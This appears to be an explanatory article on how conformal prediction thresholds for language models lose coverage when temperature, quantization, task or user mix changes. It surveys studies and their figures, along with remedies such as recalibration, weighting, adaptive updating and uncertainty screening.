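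### The same models with different settings

In October 2026, Doula and Mühlhäuser published an audit of what happens when the settings change after calibration. They tested eight models with 1.5 to about 7 billion parameters, using twelve combinations of precision (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) and temperature (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). The four benchmarks were CommonsenseQA, DBpedia, MMLU-Pro and MobileActions, a dataset of commands for phones. They used LAC with a 90% target and 2,500 to 8,000 labelled questions per benchmark, so small samples can't explain the results.

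In the main experiment, the models always ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, while the threshold came from each of the twelve combinations in turn. These are the coverage figures, averaged over the eight models:

| Benchmark | Matching threshold | Average of the 11 others | Worst of the 11 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
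| DBpedia | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The last column shows the average across models, using the worst threshold for each model. The lowest single result on MMLU-Pro was 44.3%, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

A user could easily mistake this failure for an improvement because the smaller sets look more precise. On MMLU-Pro, the average set held 7.1 options with the matching threshold and 4.0 with the other thresholds, but the smaller sets were leaving out correct answers.

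The other two scores had the same problem on MMLU-Pro. With APS, coverage fell from 97.1% with a matching threshold to an average of 72.8% without one. With RAPS, it fell only from 95.5% to 87.6%, but the RAPS sets with a matching threshold held an average of 8.5 options, out of an average of about 9.5 available per question.

### Why a mismatched threshold excludes correct answers

Suppose a labelled question has option probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 at a temperature of 1, and its second option is correct. A new question has probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, and again the second option is correct. If the labelled question supplies the LAC cutoff, the two correct answers compare like this:

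| Temperature | Cutoff, from the labelled question | New question's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 20% |

When the cutoff is computed at the same temperature the model runs at, the new question's correct answer is above the cutoff and enters the set at either temperature. But if the cutoff is computed at a temperature of 2 and the model then runs at 0.5, the correct answer has a probability of 20%, below the cutoff of 26%, so the set leaves it out. Lowering the temperature reduced the probability of the correct answer, which wasn't the model's first choice, but the cutoff stayed the same.

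For an accurate model, raising the temperature after calibration can instead leave prediction sets empty. Suppose the top option is correct on both questions, and the cutoff now comes from the 0.60 question. At a temperature of 0.5, the cutoff is 79%. If the model then runs at a temperature of 2, the other question's top option falls from 91% to 49%, so its set is empty.

Qwen2.5 7B, which was very accurate on DBpedia, seems to be an extreme case. At 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, its coverage with the worst threshold was 88.1%. The average over all four temperatures was 22.0%, a quarter of that, so coverage at the three higher temperatures must have been about zero. The average set size fell by the same proportion, so nearly all of those sets were empty, which an operator would at least notice.

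### Temperature or quantization?

Doula and Mühlhäuser ran two more experiments to separate the effects of temperature and precision. When they kept the running temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three levels of precision, coverage on MMLU-Pro with mismatched thresholds was 64.8%, almost the same as before. When they kept the precision at 4 bits and averaged over the four running temperatures, coverage was 84.2%, or 71.9% with the worst threshold. The loss of coverage therefore came much more from running at a low temperature than from the precision of the running model.

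They conclude that either temperature or quantization alone can cause the failure. These averages don't establish that for quantization, because the mismatched thresholds came from all eleven other combinations, nine of which had a different temperature from the running model.

Averaging over temperatures also hides errors in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, average coverage with mismatched thresholds was 90.6%, which looks fine, but some combinations covered too much and others too little. As a result, the sets grew from 2.0 options to 2.5 on average.

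Changes in temperature are easier to handle than changes in quantization. Temperature only divides the raw scores, so a system with access to those scores can compute its option probabilities at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature it uses to generate text. Quantization changes the raw scores and has been seen to affect calibration, so a new build needs a new threshold.

### The price of preparing for every setting

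Doula and Mühlhäuser offer two conservative fixes for when the operator doesn't know which settings will be in use. The simpler one computes a threshold for each combination of settings and uses the largest. A larger threshold never removes an option, so the sets reach the target under every combination tested, provided that the labelled and new questions are exchangeable within each combination.

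The second repair tries to identify the settings from the model's output:

1. Use half of the labelled data to compute a threshold for each combination, at 95% coverage instead of 90%.
2. For a new question, work out how large its set would be under each threshold. A classifier uses these sizes to predict which combination is running.
3. Use conformal prediction to turn the classifier's output into a set of plausible combinations that contains the true one 95% of the time.
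4. Apply the largest threshold among the plausible combinations.

The two steps can each fail 5% of the time, so overall coverage is at least 90%. Both repairs restored coverage on MMLU-Pro, but they made the sets larger:

| Running settings | Matching threshold | Largest threshold | Two-stage repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, temperature 0.5 | 7.1 options | 7.5 options | 8.6 options |
| 4-bit, average over four temperatures | 7.1 options | 8.9 options | 9.2 options |

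Using the largest threshold seems to add few options to the sets in the first row because a temperature of 0.5 usually needs that threshold anyway. At higher temperatures, the same threshold includes many options that a threshold matched to the temperature would exclude. The two-stage sets in the second row contained nearly every option, so they gave the user almost no information.

Pooling the labelled results from all twelve combinations is less conservative. It gives valid coverage if the settings used after deployment occur in the same proportions as in the pooled data. At 4-bit precision, pooled thresholds covered 89.7% of MMLU-Pro questions on average over the four temperatures, but only 68.6% at a temperature of 0.5, which is the coverage a user gets if their phone always runs at that setting.

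### Moving a threshold to another task

Confidence thresholds for abstaining have the same weakness. Shen took thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge, with a limit of 20% errors among the answered questions, and applied them to TruthfulQA. Three of the five models had no certified threshold on ARC-Challenge, so at least those thresholds must have come without a certificate. Shen then repeated the test after fitting a separate temperature for each task:

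| Model | Answer rate, raw | Error, raw | Answer rate, scaled | Error, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | no answers |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

Before scaling, every model exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. After scaling, the largest Gemma model exceeded it by only 0.9 points. This model's stated confidence was too high on TruthfulQA but ranked the answers moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.640. Once scaling had corrected this overconfidence, the threshold could reject the weaker answers, although this left almost two thirds of the questions unanswered.

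Scaling couldn't help Llama 3.1 8B, whose AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.519, barely above the chance level of 0.5. Its error rate without abstaining was 49.3%, so the threshold was not filtering out mistakes. The smaller Gemma model stopped answering altogether, which avoided errors but made it useless.

The Qwen models probably failed for a different reason. Both already had error rates below 20% on ARC-Challenge without abstaining. Shen's method picks the lowest threshold that meets the limit, so it chose one that accepted every answer, which offers no protection on a harder task. Using labelled questions from TruthfulQA itself did produce a useful threshold for the 14-billion-parameter model.

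### What average coverage hides

A system can miss its coverage target for some users even if nothing changes after deployment. Mariya found that, against a target of 90%, coverage across subjects with at least 30 questions ranged from 81% (microbiology) to 96% in English and from 78% (surgery) to 96% in Arabic.

Some of this spread is due to chance. If true coverage were 90%, measured coverage on 74 microbiology questions would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The microbiology result is nine points low, which is suspicious, but Mariya looked at many subjects, and the lowest of many results can fall well below the target by chance. The surgery result, from 128 questions, is more than four standard deviations below the target, which is hard to explain by chance even for the lowest of about twenty subjects.

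For someone who asks only about surgery in Arabic, the sets miss the correct answer about 22% of the time, more than twice the promised rate. Overall coverage can therefore fall when the users change. If half of all questions were of this kind and the other half had 90% coverage, overall coverage would fall to 84%, even though the system would treat each question as before.

### Recomputing thresholds, overall or by group

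Recomputing the threshold under the new conditions is the most reliable remedy. After a change of prompt, temperature or build, the old labelled questions still have the same correct answers, so the user only needs to run them again. At 2.55 seconds per question, the slowest average speed in Shen's tests, 1,000 questions take about 43 minutes on a laptop. New users or subjects require more work because someone has to label a sample of the new questions.

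Separate thresholds for each group protect against a change in the mix of questions. If coverage is 90% in surgery and 90% in every other subject, overall coverage remains 90% however many surgery questions arrive. This assumes that the system can identify which group a question belongs to and that the distribution of questions within each group doesn't change. The thresholds provide no protection for a subject that had no labelled questions.

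### Weighting the labelled questions

If the new questions have no labels, weighting can make the old ones resemble them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, build on a method that gives each labelled question the weight:

weight = frequency of such questions in deployment / frequency among the labelled questions

Suppose surgery makes up half of the labelled questions but 90% of those in deployment. Each surgery question then has a weight of 1.8, and each non-surgery question has a weight of 0.2. The threshold is the score at which the weighted share of labelled questions reaches 90%, with some weight reserved for the new question.

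Weighted conformal prediction assumes that only the mix of questions has changed and that each question still has the same correct answer. It can't correct for a change in temperature or model build, because the mix of questions stays the same and every weight is therefore 1.

Reweighting the labelled questions also stops being useful when the shift is large. If only one of 100 labelled questions is about surgery but all of the new ones are, the labelled surgery question gets a weight of 100 and the other 99 get zero. Each new question also gets a weight of 100 when its set is built, so half of the total weight is on a question whose score is unknown. The threshold becomes infinite, and every set contains every option.

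Estimating the weights is difficult for text because almost every prompt is unique. Lin and colleagues convert each prompt into an embedding and train a classifier to distinguish labelled prompts from new, unlabelled ones. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of being new, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. To stop an unusual new prompt from dominating the calculation, they replace its weight with a fixed one, by default the largest weight among the labelled prompts. On MMLU, this gave more reliable coverage than the standard method, especially when the subjects differed greatly.

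In an earlier approach, the user picks the weights by judgement. This allows any kind of shift, but coverage can fall below the target by an amount that depends on how much the two distributions differ. The user can't measure that difference without labels from the new distribution.

### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

Some systems learn the correct answer soon after each prediction, for example when a laboratory result comes back. Gibbs and Candès proposed a method for this situation in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. It updates α after every question:

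new α = old α + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The changes cancel out at nine successes for every miss.

This guarantee doesn't need exchangeability. Every set contains every option once α falls below zero, so misses stop, and every set is empty once α rises above one, so every question is a miss. This keeps α from drifting far in either direction, so the average miss rate over T questions stays within about 1/(γT) of the target. With γ = 0.01, the bound is ten percentage points after 1,000 questions and one point after 10,000.

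The method controls only average coverage over time, so it can be poor for a while after a sudden change. The method also needs the correct answers, which an offline assistant on a phone will rarely receive.

### Screening out unusual questions

The last remedy is to refuse questions that look too different from the labelled ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, measure how uncertain the model is about each question, using the entropy of its answers, and compute:

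p = (1 + number of labelled questions at least as uncertain) / (n + 1)

If only 3 of 199 labelled questions are at least as uncertain as the new one, p is 4/200, or 2%. The system declines to answer when p is below a level the user has chosen, such as 5%. A stricter version counts a labelled question only if its own prediction set, built from the other labelled questions, contains the correct answer.

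Wang and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They set the threshold on psychology questions and applied it to 13 other subjects, allowing a miss rate of up to 28%. Most subjects exceeded that rate, and in mathematics the sets missed the correct answer 83% of the time. Many sets were empty because the psychology threshold was too strict for harder subjects. After screening, the miss rate in mathematics was 15%. With stricter screening, every subject stayed within the limit, and when the threshold came from psychology, each remaining question had exactly one answer in its set.

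Those results describe the questions that passed the screen, which were probably the easy ones. The model did not get better at mathematics, so the miss rate must be read alongside the number of questions refused. The screen also rejects only high-uncertainty questions, so it lets through confident mistakes about an unfamiliar subject.

Wang and colleagues also report violations within single subjects, which they attribute to unusual questions. The evidence for this is weak. In one case, Qwen2 7B's miss rate on health questions averaged 10.2% over 100 random splits, against a limit of 10%. Random splits of one dataset are exchangeable by construction, and chance could easily produce a difference of 0.2 points.
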